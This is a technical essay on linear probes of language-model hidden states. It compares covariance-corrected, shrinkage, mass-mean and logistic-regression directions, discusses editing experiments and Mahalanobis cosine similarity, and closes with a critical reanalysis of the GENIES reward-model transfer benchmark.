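The covariance estimate has no inverse if there are fewer examples than dimensions, because n examples can vary in at most n − 2 directions around their two class means. With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,098 directions, so whitening would divide by zero.

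Having more examples than dimensions makes the covariance matrix invertible but doesn't make the inverse reliable. If the hidden states had a true variance of 1 in every direction, no correction would be needed. Yet with 8,192 examples of 4,096-dimensional hidden states, the estimated variances would still range from about 0.09 to 2.9, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. The correction divides by these estimates, so sampling error alone would make it weight some directions about 34 times as much as others, with the most weight on directions whose variance the sample underestimates.

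Three repairs are common. One adds a ridge term, as in the family Σ + λI. Sadeghi and Becker point out that this amounts to averaging. Up to a constant factor, Σ + λI equals

(1 − γ)Σ + γτI, with γ = λ/(λ + τ)

where τ is the average within-class variance per coordinate. The ridge therefore pulls the estimate toward a covariance that has the same total variance but is equal in all directions. At λ = τ, the two parts have equal weight. Statisticians know this method as regularised discriminant analysis, which Jerome Friedman proposed in 1989.

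Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage uses the same kind of average but computes γ from the data to minimize the expected squared error of the estimated matrix. This γ may not give the best classification on the source, and its formula includes no adjustment for a shifted target.

The third repair keeps only the diagonal of Σ. This makes the estimate easy to invert, but it can miss the interference entirely. In the two-dimensional example, dividing δ = (2, 0) by the variances 1.69 and 2.81 leaves the direction at (1, 0), because all the information needed to cancel the nuisance is in the discarded off-diagonal entry, 1.92.

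Shrinkage also moves a probe toward the mass-mean direction, whatever the reason for using it. In the table, the halfway probe scores 6 points lower than the fully corrected probe on the source, but 11 points higher when a new nuisance along (0, 1) replaces the old one. When the new nuisance is added to the old one, the halfway probe beats both the mass-mean and fully corrected probes. Tuning λ on held-out source data selects the amount of correction that suits the source, which may not be the best amount for the target.

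### What the correction gained in real hidden states

The gain can be large on data like the source. Sadeghi and Becker split each of their two datasets in half, keeping all answers to a question in the same half, then computed directions from one half and tested them on the other. In all six combinations of dataset and language model, a direction near λ = τ worked best, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference.

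Going further toward the full correction also hurt. Sadeghi and Becker tried values of λ down to τ/1000, but in every combination, all the directions within one standard error of the best had λ between about 0.3τ and 3τ. So the best probe on held-out source data was heavily shrunk. All these tests used the dataset that supplied the directions, and they did not test transfer to other truthfulness data.

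The same pattern appears in Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They tested whether probes can detect hallucinations, meaning statements that are false or that the source material does not support. Three datasets supplied factual and hallucinated texts: TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848). Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters read the texts, and the researchers took the hidden state at the last token. In each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, they fitted probes on four-fifths of the examples, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every example had served as test data. The averages were:

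| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the mean difference | 0.834 |
| LDA with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Whitening, then logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.790 |

Shrinkage LDA closed 73% of the gap between the mean difference and penalised logistic regression. Lee and colleagues conclude that the gap mostly reflects the difficulty of estimating a covariance in thousands of dimensions. A small neural network did no better than penalised logistic regression, which is consistent with their conclusion.

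The probe that gave 0.834 was probably already partly corrected, because all the methods standardised the hidden states first, which corrects for the diagonal of the covariance. Most of the jump to 0.920 would then come from correcting for the off-diagonal entries, which was also needed in the two-dimensional example. The size of the gain is less certain than three decimals suggest. On TruthfulQA, the paper reports an average of about 0.82 for the mean-difference projection in one part and 0.893 for a mean-difference method in another.

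Whitening did worse than no correction, although in theory it gives the best direction. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because whitening amplifies noise in low-variance directions. The training sets were small for whitening. Each TruthfulQA set had about 3,300 examples, fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions of a hidden state.

The L2 penalty probably made the problem worse. On the original hidden states, a probe needs large weights to use a low-variance direction, and the penalty discourages large weights. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, which removes this protection. A strong penalty then pushes logistic regression toward the mean difference of the whitened data, which is the full covariance correction without shrinkage.

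All five averages measure what covariance correction gains when source and target data have the same distribution. They therefore don't contradict the advice to leave the correction out when the distributions differ.

Lee and colleagues report some results under shift, but they don't compare the mean-difference direction with a corrected or logistic-regression probe. In a pilot with 817 examples, they computed a mean-difference direction from the dataset's own texts and applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to TruthfulQA questions. Its AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance. This failure matters for reward models because they usually score text generated by a language model.

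Lee and colleagues also trained penalised logistic-regression probes on one of the three datasets and adapted them to another using 500 labelled examples from the target. The average AUROC was 0.703, compared with 0.931 when source and target were the same dataset. Because the adaptation used target labels, these results don't show how well a probe trained only on the source would transfer.

The mean differences point in very different directions across datasets. Their average cosine, ignoring sign, was about 0.12, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. When Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, the cosine between the halves was 0.85. They suggest that the datasets contain different kinds of hallucination, each with its own direction. If so, the signal itself changes between datasets, and neither keeping nor dropping the covariance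 correction can restore it.

### Comparing two probes on the target

Cosines like these weight every direction in the space of hidden states equally, but a difference between two probes matters only if the target data vary in the direction where the probes differ. In the two-dimensional example, the ideal probe is (1, 0) both when the nuisance vanishes and when a nuisance along (0, 1) replaces it. The corrected source probe has a cosine of 0.83 with this ideal in both cases, but its accuracy is 95% when the nuisance vanishes and 75% when the new one replaces it.

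A measure that weights directions by how much the target data vary along them is the subject of Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. For two directions u and v it is

MCS(u, v) = uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu · vᵀMv)

where M is the covariance of all the target hidden states, with both classes pooled. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. Taking u as the source probe and v as a probe fitted on the target, MCS measures how closely the source probe agrees with one that had the right labels. In the example it is 0.96 when the nuisance vanishes and 0.62 when the new one replaces it, so it registers the difference that the ordinary cosine misses.

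Ying and colleagues tested how well MCS tracks transfer on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks, using hidden states from three language models. For each source-target pair, they fit the reference probe and computed M on half of the target data, then measured the source probe's AUROC on the other half. In each of eight combinations of model, layer and subject, a linear fit on MCS explained at least 93% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 6% to 72% for ordinary cosine.

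Their explanation starts from a quantity s, the distance between the two classes' mean scores on the target, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are equally common and the scores are Gaussian, AUROC is Φ(s/√2). When the best possible probe separates the classes very well, MCS is close to s/√(4 + s²). Both formulas are S-shaped in s, and their bends nearly cancel when one is plotted against the other, leaving almost a straight line.

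The choice of covariance also affects the share of variation explained. For truthfulness data in Llama-3.3-70B, that share was 98% with either the full covariance or Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, but 44% with only the diagonal. For the general language tasks, using only the diagonal reduced it from 94% to almost zero. Whether a probe transfers therefore depends in large part on how the components of a hidden state vary together, which their separate variances don't capture.

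MCS has two limits as a way to choose between mass-mean and logistic regression. First, the reference probe on the target has to be close to the corrected direction. When Ying and colleagues used mean-difference probes instead, the share explained fell from 98% to 79%. Second, although their formula allows any source direction, including mass-mean, the source probes in their main experiments all came from logistic regression.

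MCS also requires labelled target data, for the reference probe and for checking the result. An experimenter with those labels can measure each probe's AUROC directly. MCS is therefore more useful for explaining why a probe failed on a stand-in target than for predicting which probe will work on responses that nobody can label.

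## Arguments that a mean difference should transfer better

Without labels from the target distribution, an experimenter has to choose between probes on general grounds. The arguments for the mass-mean direction rest on a theorem about what linear probes can use, experiments in which researchers edit hidden states, and the small sampling error of an average. Each argument needs a further assumption before it applies to how well a probe ranks responses in the target distribution.

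### The guarantee from equal means

A linear probe can learn nothing about a label unless the class means differ, and every useful probe direction has a positive inner product with the mean difference δ. Both statements are theorems, but they don't imply that δ is the safest direction to carry over to new data.

The first theorem comes from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, which presents a method for erasing a concept from hidden states. If good and bad responses have the same mean hidden state μ, no score w·h + b has a lower expected loss than the best constant score. This holds for the logistic loss and for any other loss that is convex in the score. The proof takes three steps:

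1. Within each class, the average loss is at least the loss at the average score. This is Jensen's inequality for convex functions.
2. The average score is w·μ + b in both classes, because the means are equal.
3. The expected loss is therefore at least that of the constant score w·μ + b, and the best constant does at least as well.

The converse holds for the logistic loss. If a share π of the responses are good, the gradient with respect to w, evaluated at w = 0 with the best constant term, is −π(1 − π)δ, so a small step along δ lowers the loss unless δ is zero.

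Marks and Tegmark point out that to erase a label by projecting out a single direction, an experimenter has to project out δ, the difference between the class means. Projecting out the logistic-regression direction instead leaves the class means different, unless that direction is parallel to δ, and a new probe can use the remaining difference.

Nora Belrose proved the second theorem in a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. A linear probe is useful if its expected loss on the source is lower than that of every constant. The direction w of any useful probe satisfies w·δ > 0. If instead w·δ ≤ 0, good responses score no higher on average than bad ones. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every score with its class average cannot raise the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average cannot raise it either, because this never lowers the good scores or raises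 the bad ones. The result is a constant with expected loss no higher than the probe's, so the probe is not useful. Conversely, any w with w·δ > 0 becomes useful with a suitable scale and constant b.

The condition w·δ > 0 is weak because it allows any angle below 90° between w and δ. A useful logistic-regression probe satisfies it too, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer δ to that probe.

Both theorems are also about loss, whereas a reward model only has to rank. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a study of concept erasure in image embeddings, that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the class means are equal. Suppose 90% of good responses score 1, the other 10% score −9, and every bad response scores 0. Both classes average 0, so this score cannot beat a constant on any convex loss, but it ranks the good response higher in 90% of comparisons.

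He and colleagues also found that a label can remain readable within subgroups after its overall mean difference has been removed. They applied the LEACE eraser to chest X-ray embeddings to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. Tube status was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. A target that is one subgroup of the source can therefore have a mean difference that the pooled δ doesn't reflect.

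The main gap in the argument is that nothing in the proofs connects δ, the mean difference on the source, to δ_T, the mean difference on the target. By the same theorem, a probe w is useful on the target, after rescaling, only if w·δ_T > 0. In the earlier example, δ = (1, 3) and the corrected direction is (1, ⅓). If δ_T = (−1, 1), the inner product with δ_T is 2 for mass-mean and −0.67 for the corrected direction, so only mass-mean meets this condition. If δ_T = (3, −2), the inner products are −3 and 2.33, so only the corrected direction meets it.

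The argument would work if δ_T = δ + e, where e can point in any direction and has length at most r. For a probe direction w of length 1, the smallest possible value of w·δ_T is then w·δ − r. The mass-mean direction, which is parallel to δ, makes this value as large as possible and keeps it positive as long as r is below ‖δ‖. A probe at angle θ to δ tolerates drift only up to ‖δ‖cos θ. The corrected direction in the example is at 53° to δ, so it would tolerate only 60% as much drift as mass-mean.

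But real shifts may well be more likely in some directions than others, and then the worst case over all directions is the wrong one to guard against. The bound also covers only the average gap between good and bad scores. Accuracy also depends on the spread of the scores, and covariance correction reduces that spread whenever the target keeps the source's pattern of variation. Drift can also exceed the limit. Lee and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.12 between the mean differences of three hallucination datasets. Two vectors of equal length at that cosine are 1.33 times their length apart, which is too far for even mass-mean to have a guarantee.

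Belrose's post mentions findings that mean differences read out concepts robustly under distribution shift, but she leaves explaining them to future work.

### The argument from causation

Editing hidden states along the mean difference δ often works better than editing them along a logistic-regression direction. If adding a vector to a hidden state changes the model's answer in the expected way, the model presumably uses that direction, or something close to it, to compute the answer. A direction the model uses should be more likely to keep predicting the label on new data than one that merely correlates with the label in the source data. If this is right, δ should also be the better probe under shift.

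#### Why edits along δ are a safe choice

An additive edit replaces h with h + a·u, where u is a unit vector and a sets the strength. Suppose the model's own assessment of a statement is a linear score β·h + α. The experimenter doesn't know β, and the model's concept may differ somewhat from the experimenter's labels. The only assumption is that this score is useful, in the sense defined above, for predicting those labels. The edit changes the score by a(u·β). Belrose proved that, among all unit vectors u, δ/‖δ‖ maximises the worst-case value of u·β over all useful scores.

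The proof splits β into cδ plus a part perpendicular to δ. By the earlier theorem, c is positive, so an edit along δ always moves the score the right way. If the edit direction u has any component perpendicular to δ, some useful β has a large component opposite to it, and an edit along u moves that β's score the wrong way.

The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. Since c can be arbitrarily close to zero, an edit along δ may do almost nothing. The theorem is also about editing, and doesn't involve target data or probe accuracy.

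In a follow-up post for EleutherAI, Belrose showed that δ is also the best direction for erasure when the experimenter knows every label. With balanced classes, the smallest edit that removes all linear information about the label subtracts δ/2 from each good example and adds δ/2 to each bad one.

#### What the edits did in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark compared edits to the hidden states of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. Each prompt contained two claims about the meaning of Spanish words, each followed by the verdict TRUE or FALSE, and then a third claim without a verdict. They measured the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE as the next word. They then added a probe direction to the hidden states at the end of a false claim, or subtracted it for a true one, and measured the difference again.

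Each result is a normalised indirect effect. For edits from false to true it is

(PD*⁻ − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

where PD⁺ and PD⁻ are the average probability differences for unedited true and false claims, and PD*⁻ is the average for edited false claims. If unedited true claims average 0.6, unedited false claims −0.6 and edited false claims 0.3, the effect is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. Zero means that the edit did nothing. One means that the model labels edited false claims TRUE as confidently as it labels real true ones.

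The probes' training data contained no Spanish words, so the experiment involves a topic shift. In each cell below, the first number is for logistic regression and the second for mass-mean.

| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
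| The same, plus negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| The same, plus "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

Marks and Tegmark report that mass-mean had the larger effect in 7 of 8 conditions. Averaging the two edit directions for each model and set of true and false statements gives the same count. The size of the lead depends heavily on the model. With city statements, mass-mean's effect from false to true was six times logistic regression's at 13B, but the two were nearly equal at 70B.

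Some of mass-mean's lead may come from the size of the edits. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false training statement gave the same probe score as the average true one. For mass-mean, the scaled edit is δ. For logistic regression, it is the projection of δ onto w, which has length ‖δ‖cos θ and is shorter than δ unless the two directions coincide. At a cosine of 0.25, the logistic edit would be a quarter as long as the mass-mean edit.

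Sadeghi and Becker controlled for strength differently, by comparing edits that changed a model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, the direction with λ = τ, which was the best probe on held-out data, shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as δ did. No other member of the family clearly beat δ. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had 27% to 56% more effect than δ, but when they used matching texts for probing and editing, this gain vanished in two of the three models and shrank in the third. So δ's advantage over corrected directions doesn't seem to be an artefact of edit size, at least for truthfulness.

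Logistic regression can also produce good editing directions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, such as requests for JSON and for plain text. Adding the average of four logistic-regression directions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's hidden states reached a peak success rate of 0.530. The covariance-corrected mass-mean direction reached 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. This is evidence against the corrected direction and against any general claim that logistic regression finds poor editing directions, but the comparison did not include plain δ.

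#### Do causal directions classify better under shift?

The argument also requires that probes with a larger effect on the model's output classify new data better. Marks and Tegmark's results don't show this. Their mass-mean and logistic-regression probes had very similar accuracy on the Spanish statements, although their effects differed so much on those same statements. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish statements, but at 13B it cut mass-mean's false-to-true effect from 0.71 to 0.26.

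The last row of the table fits the premise even less well. These probes were trained on texts that ended in either a language model's most likely next word or its 100th most likely, rather than on factual claims. The resulting mass-mean directions had effects of 0.70 and 0.68 from false to true, close to those of real truth probes. But they classified truth badly, with accuracy below chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be the improbable ones. (A negated statement such as "The city of Paris is not in Japan" is true but has an unlikely ending.) Marks and Tegmark suggest that the edits worked because true Spanish translations are also probable text, with a correlation of 0.95, but they leave the question open. A direction can therefore have a large effect on a model's true-or-false outputs and still be useless for recognising truth in other data.

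Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide better support for the premise in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They wanted to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly. They first found the parts of the hidden state that carry the steps of a computation by copying one part from one run of the model into another and checking whether the answer changed as it should under their account of the computation. Then they trained linear probes on these causal parts, on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and on background parts with no known role.

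The test data included changes that should not matter to the task, such as typos, rephrased prompts and translations. On one task, recalling facts about named things, the causal and last-token probes had the same AUROC of 0.895 before the shift. When the prompts were in another language, the causal probe scored 0.910 and the last-token probe 0.808. Across all ten shifts in five tasks, the causal probes averaged an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.71 for the last-token probes and 0.68 for the background ones. The lead over the last-token probes came entirely from three of the tasks, and the two kinds of probe performed almost identically on the other two.

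This is good evidence that features a model uses can be more robust than features chosen without regard to their role. It isn't evidence for mass-mean probes, because Huang and colleagues varied which part of the hidden state a probe reads and fitted every one of these probes with the logistic loss. They also found exceptions in early layers, where some features had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly under shift, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

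#### How much a successful edit proves

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, question whether a successful edit shows what the model uses. They revisited a method that makes a model more truthful by adding mean differences to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). The method selects the heads where logistic-regression probes detect truthfulness best. Mean-difference edits worked much better on these heads than on 16 random ones.

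Wang and Veitch then used a technique for training models on preferences to search for the best edit at each set of heads. These edits worked about as well at random heads as at the selected ones, and both came close to training the model at every head. Of 24 randomly chosen heads, five were as effective when edited alone, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. A successful edit at some location is therefore weak evidence that the model represents truthfulness there.

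Their criticism concerns locations, but comparing mass-mean with logistic regression means comparing directions at one location. A similar worry still applies, since an edit might push a model toward the word TRUE without changing its assessment of the claim. The worry is smaller for edits along δ than for optimised edits, because Marks and Tegmark did not choose δ for its effect on the output. They computed it from hidden states of statements on another topic, without using the verdicts they later measured.

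### The argument from estimation

Every probe direction is estimated from a finite sample, so it contains some error. The mass-mean direction uses all examples equally within each class, while the maximum-margin direction depends only on the few nearest the boundary. Mass-mean should therefore contain less sample-specific error and lose less performance when the data change.

The four-response example shows the difference in stability. Its good responses were at (0.25, 0) and (0.75, 3), and its bad responses were at the same points reflected through the origin. If the good response nearest the boundary moves to (0.25, 0.25), and its reflection moves to match, the maximum-margin direction rotates by 45°, from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The mass-mean direction rotates by 1.3°, from (1, 3) to (1, 3.25).

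Averaging also helps with labelling errors, which are common in human preference data. If annotators mislabel a random share ε of a balanced dataset, the expected mean difference shrinks from δ to (1 − 2ε)δ but keeps its direction. On separable data, logistic regression without a penalty moves toward a boundary that fits even the wrong labels, and the mislabelled examples can end up determining its direction.

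Outliers have the opposite effect. Moving the far response from (0.75, 3) to (0.75, 30), again with its mirror image, turns the mass-mean direction by 17° but does not change the maximum-margin direction.

#### The sampling error of δ

The sampling error has a simple formula. The mean of n independent hidden states with covariance Σ has covariance Σ/n, and the errors of two independent means add. The estimated mean difference therefore has covariance

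Cov(δ̂) = Σ⁺/n⁺ + Σ⁻/n⁻

where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariances within the two classes, and n⁺ and n⁻ the numbers of examples. With a shared covariance and n examples split evenly, this is 4Σ/n.

This error is substantial in thousands of dimensions. Suppose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, each with a variance of 1 within the classes, and the true δ has length 4. With 1,000 examples, the error has a typical length of √(4 × 4,096/1,000), or about 4, which is as long as δ itself and puts the estimated direction about 45° from the true one. With 10,000 examples, the angle falls to about 18°.

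Collecting a good and a bad response to every prompt removes the prompt's contribution to the error in δ̂. With n independent pairs, the covariance of δ̂ is the covariance of the within-pair difference divided by n. This equals 2U/n, where S and U are the shared and separate covariances from before. If the n good and n bad responses came from unrelated prompts, it would be 2(S + U)/n.

The effect of estimation error on transfer depends on the error's direction. Even if Σ is known exactly, the estimated corrected direction Σ⁻¹δ̂ has covariance 4Σ⁻¹/n, so its error is largest where the source varies least. Suppose the source has variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in a second. In the first direction, the weights of both probes have an error variance of 4/n. In the second, the error variance is 0.04/n for mass-mean and 400/n for the corrected probe. The corrected probe's large error does little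 harm on the source, where it adds only 400/n × 0.01 = 4/n to the variance of the scores. If the second direction has variance 1 on the target, the same error adds 400/n.

This is the most direct link between sampling error and distribution shift, and it favours mass-mean when a shift adds variation in directions that varied little in the source. In directions where the source already varies a lot, mass-mean has the larger error, which lowers its accuracy on both source and target.

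#### What a penalty changes

The contrast with the maximum-margin direction applies to logistic regression only when the data are separable and the penalty is very weak. A strong penalty pulls the fitted direction toward δ, which gives logistic regression much of the same stability.

A fitted logistic-regression probe sometimes has nearly the same direction as a mass-mean probe. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the two directions layer by layer in a Llama and a Qwen model. Their average cosine for compassion was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. A cosine of 0.99 puts the directions about 8° apart, so the choice between them can hardly matter. The paper treats the wider gap for honesty in Qwen as a possible reason to prefer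 logistic regression when classes are hard to separate, because logistic regression fits its direction to classification and not just to the two means.

More labels reduce sampling error but don't bring δ closer to δ_T. With enough data, both methods converge to fixed directions, and the better method is the one whose direction suits the target better.

### What experiments have to settle

Under the guarantee, whether the mass-mean probe transfers better depends on how the class means move under a shift. The guarantee favours mass-mean if they move by less than the length of δ and in no particular direction. Changes in difficulty, topic or framing might move the means this way, or along a few directions that happen to suit one probe. Finding out which requires tests on labelled stand-in targets.

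The editing experiments make it fairly likely that a model's verdicts depend on something closer to δ than to the corrected direction. Separate measurements are needed to show whether this helps a probe rank unfamiliar responses, because on the Spanish statements the two directions had very different effects when used for editing but almost the same accuracy as probes.

The most specific prediction comes from the estimation argument. Mass-mean's lead over logistic regression should be greatest when labels are few or noisy and the penalty is weak, and it should shrink as the penalty or the number of examples grows. So if an experiment fits logistic regression only at a single weak penalty, its results can't show whether mass-mean won because of the direction of δ or because logistic regression had too little regularisation.

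## What the GENIES reward-model benchmark shows

The claim that mass-mean directions make reward models transfer better rests largely on GENIES. Clymer and colleagues fitted reward models on response pairs from one dataset and counted how often each model picked the better response in pairs from another. On a set of hard shifts, a mass-mean method scored 12% on their main measure, compared with 4% for ordinary fine-tuning. But they did not test a logistic-regression probe, and most of mass-mean's lead comes from a single shift.

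### The shifts and the competing methods

The 69 shifts fall into eight categories. Six contain "extreme" shifts, in which the target differs from the source in a large, obvious way, such as the skill it requires, its difficulty or its language. The other two contain "probing" shifts, which are meant to catch reward models that have learned the wrong rule. In one probing shift, the better response is always the shorter one in the source and always the longer one in the target. In another, the target prompt offers the responder $100 for disobeying an instruction, and the better response still obeys it.

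Fine-tuned reward models based on LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, already did well on many of these shifts, so Clymer and colleagues built the benchmark from 15 varied shifts that standard fine-tuning handled badly. This makes the benchmark harder, but it also puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage when it is compared with other methods. Some of its bad results will be due to chance, and a method that makes different mistakes can look better on these 15 shifts without being better in general.

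GENIES compared seven methods. One was a fine-tuning method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small matrices added to the model's frozen weights. Two used prompts, one with worked examples and one with a learned prefix. The other four read a direction from the model's activations, and three of those used some form of mean difference.

LoRA is not a substitute for a logistic-regression probe, because it changes the hidden states as well as the final linear layer applied to them. A performance gap between LoRA and a mass-mean method could therefore come entirely from changing the network rather than from how the final direction is fitted.

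### Differential elicitation

Raw accuracy on a target depends partly on how good the base model is at the task and partly on how often it would have preferred the better response anyway. Clymer and colleagues adjust for both with a measure called differential elicitation:

DE = (S − Z) / T

- S is the accuracy on target pairs of a reward model fitted only on the source.
- Z is the accuracy of a zero-shot rule that always picks the response to which the base model gives the higher average log-probability per token.
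- T is the "target-tuned capability", the accuracy that the best of the seven methods reaches when it trains on up to 650 examples from the target itself. (For some targets they used a cleaned version without obvious giveaways.)

For example, LLaMA-30B was fine-tuned with LoRA on Python programming tasks and tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The reward model chose the better answer in 58.8% of pairs. The zero-shot rule scored 40.7% and the target-tuned capability was 93.9%, so DE = (0.588 − 0.407)/0.939 = 0.19.

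A reward model can have a positive DE without beating chance. Random guessing has S = 0.5, so its DE on the same target is (0.5 − 0.407)/0.939, or about 0.10. Its DE rises as the zero-shot rule gets less accurate, and is about 0.5 if the rule is always wrong and T is close to 1.

Z cancels in a comparison between two methods, so the gap in DE is the gap in accuracy divided by T. Since T is close to 1 for most targets, a DE gap of 0.10 usually means a little under 10 percentage points of accuracy.

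### How Mass Mean Shift compares two responses

The winning method, Mass Mean Shift, comes from the same work on editing models toward truthfulness that Wang and Veitch later re-examined. It reads the outputs of attention heads instead of a layer's whole hidden state. In GENIES it works like this:

1. Run the model on every source prompt with its good response and again with its bad one. Save each attention head's output at the last token.
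2. For each head, train a logistic classifier to tell good responses from bad ones. Keep the 48 heads whose classifiers are most accurate on the source, and discard the classifiers.
3. For each of the 48 heads, subtract the mean output for bad responses from the mean output for good ones.
4. For a new pair, subtract the second response's output from the first's at each head. Compute the cosine similarity between this difference and the head's mean difference, which is their inner product divided by both their lengths.
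5. Average the 48 cosines. If the average is positive, response 1 wins.

Logistic regression selects the activations, and a mean difference determines which response is preferred. Because the method combines the two, its score doesn't isolate the effect of the mean difference.

The method also differs from a linear probe in that it divides each difference by its length, which gives every head equal weight however much the two responses differ there. As a result, the method compares pairs without scoring each response separately, and its preferences can be circular. Suppose there are three heads, each with a one-number output and a positive mean difference, and that responses A, B and C have outputs (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3). With single numbers, each cosine is +1 or −1, so the method prefers the response with the higher output at most of the heads. It therefore prefers A to B, B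 to C and C to A. A probe with one fixed w can't do this, because it ranks all responses by a single number. A developer who needs such a number, for instance to train a model with reinforcement learning, would have to change step 4.

### The average results

| Method | DE, 15 benchmark shifts | DE, extreme shifts | DE, probing shifts | Accuracy without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
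| Mean difference in hidden states, same prompt | 9% | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| Mean difference from yes/no contrasts | 9% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Mean difference in hidden states, other prompt | 4% | −0.03 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 4% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Guessing | −1% | −0.24 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

A method that used the model's capability perfectly would score about 48% on the benchmark shifts, but even Mass Mean Shift gets only a quarter of the way to that score.

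LoRA was more accurate than Mass Mean Shift when training and test data came from the same distribution, but less accurate on the benchmark shifts. The mass-mean hypothesis predicts this pattern. However, the two methods tied at 0.07 on the extreme shifts, and Mass Mean Shift led only on the probing shifts, by 0.05.

The second and fourth rows come from linear artificial tomography, which in GENIES takes a plain difference of means from the hidden states of 16 layers. The second row is closer than Mass Mean Shift to an ordinary mass-mean probe, and it scores 3 points lower. Prompting the model with a question about how probable it is that the responder followed the instruction lowers the score by another 5 points, to LoRA's level. Together, where the probe reads the model and how the model is prompted can therefore change the score by as much as the gap between Mass Mean Shift and fine-tuning.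 A logistic-regression probe that read the same 48 heads as Mass Mean Shift might also have scored 12%.

Clymer and colleagues also noticed that, among methods that read directions inside the model, accuracy without a shift increased almost one-to-one with transfer. They suggest that these methods differ mainly in how effectively they draw out the model's representations, and less in which representations they find. If logistic-regression probes followed the same pattern, their usual advantage on the source would carry over to the target, contrary to the mass-mean hypothesis. But LoRA and prompt-tuning did not follow the pattern, and nobody knows whether logistic-regression probes would.

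### Where the lead comes from

An appendix gives the DE for each of the 15 shifts, listed here in order of Mass Mean Shift's lead over LoRA. "General" means a mix of everyday instructions and exam questions.

| Source → target | Mass Mean Shift | LoRA | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short → long responses | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| General → sycophancy | 0.23 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Low-quality → high-quality responses | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
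| Visual pattern puzzles → US history | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.17 |
| General → visual pattern puzzles | −0.08 | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| General → answers in Spanish | 0.16 | 0.15 | −0.21 |
| General → requests for wrong answers | −0.08 | −0.09 | 0.36 |
| History textbook → history in fiction | 0.25 | 0.26 | −0.22 |
| General → rewards for disobeying | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Easy → hard instructions | 0.16 | 0.18 | −0.15 |
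| Easy → hard code | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.28 |
| General → ranking puzzles | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Mathematics → popular Reddit arguments | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| General → TruthfulQA | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| General → survival and influence | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Mass Mean Shift wins on 7 shifts and LoRA on 8. Their per-shift figures average about 15% and 8%, but the published averages are 12% and 4%. The other methods' per-shift figures also average 1 to 4 points higher than published, and the paper doesn't explain why. Mass Mean Shift leads LoRA by 6.5 points using the per-shift figures and by 8 using the published averages.

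Almost two-thirds of the 6.5-point lead comes from the shift from short to long responses. The averages over the other 14 shifts are 0.11 and 0.09. Without the sycophancy shift as well, both methods average 0.10. If the 15 shifts are treated as a sample from a larger population of shifts, the lead has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

Mass Mean Shift's score of 0.63 on short-to-long is also less impressive than it looks. Guessing scores 0.52 on this target, so the zero-shot rule must be wrong almost every time. LoRA scored zero, no better than that rule. It had presumably learned to prefer shorter responses, and it kept doing so even when 10% of its training examples came from the long-response data. Mass Mean Shift was much less misled by length, but it beat guessing by only 0.11, which puts its accuracy at about 60%.

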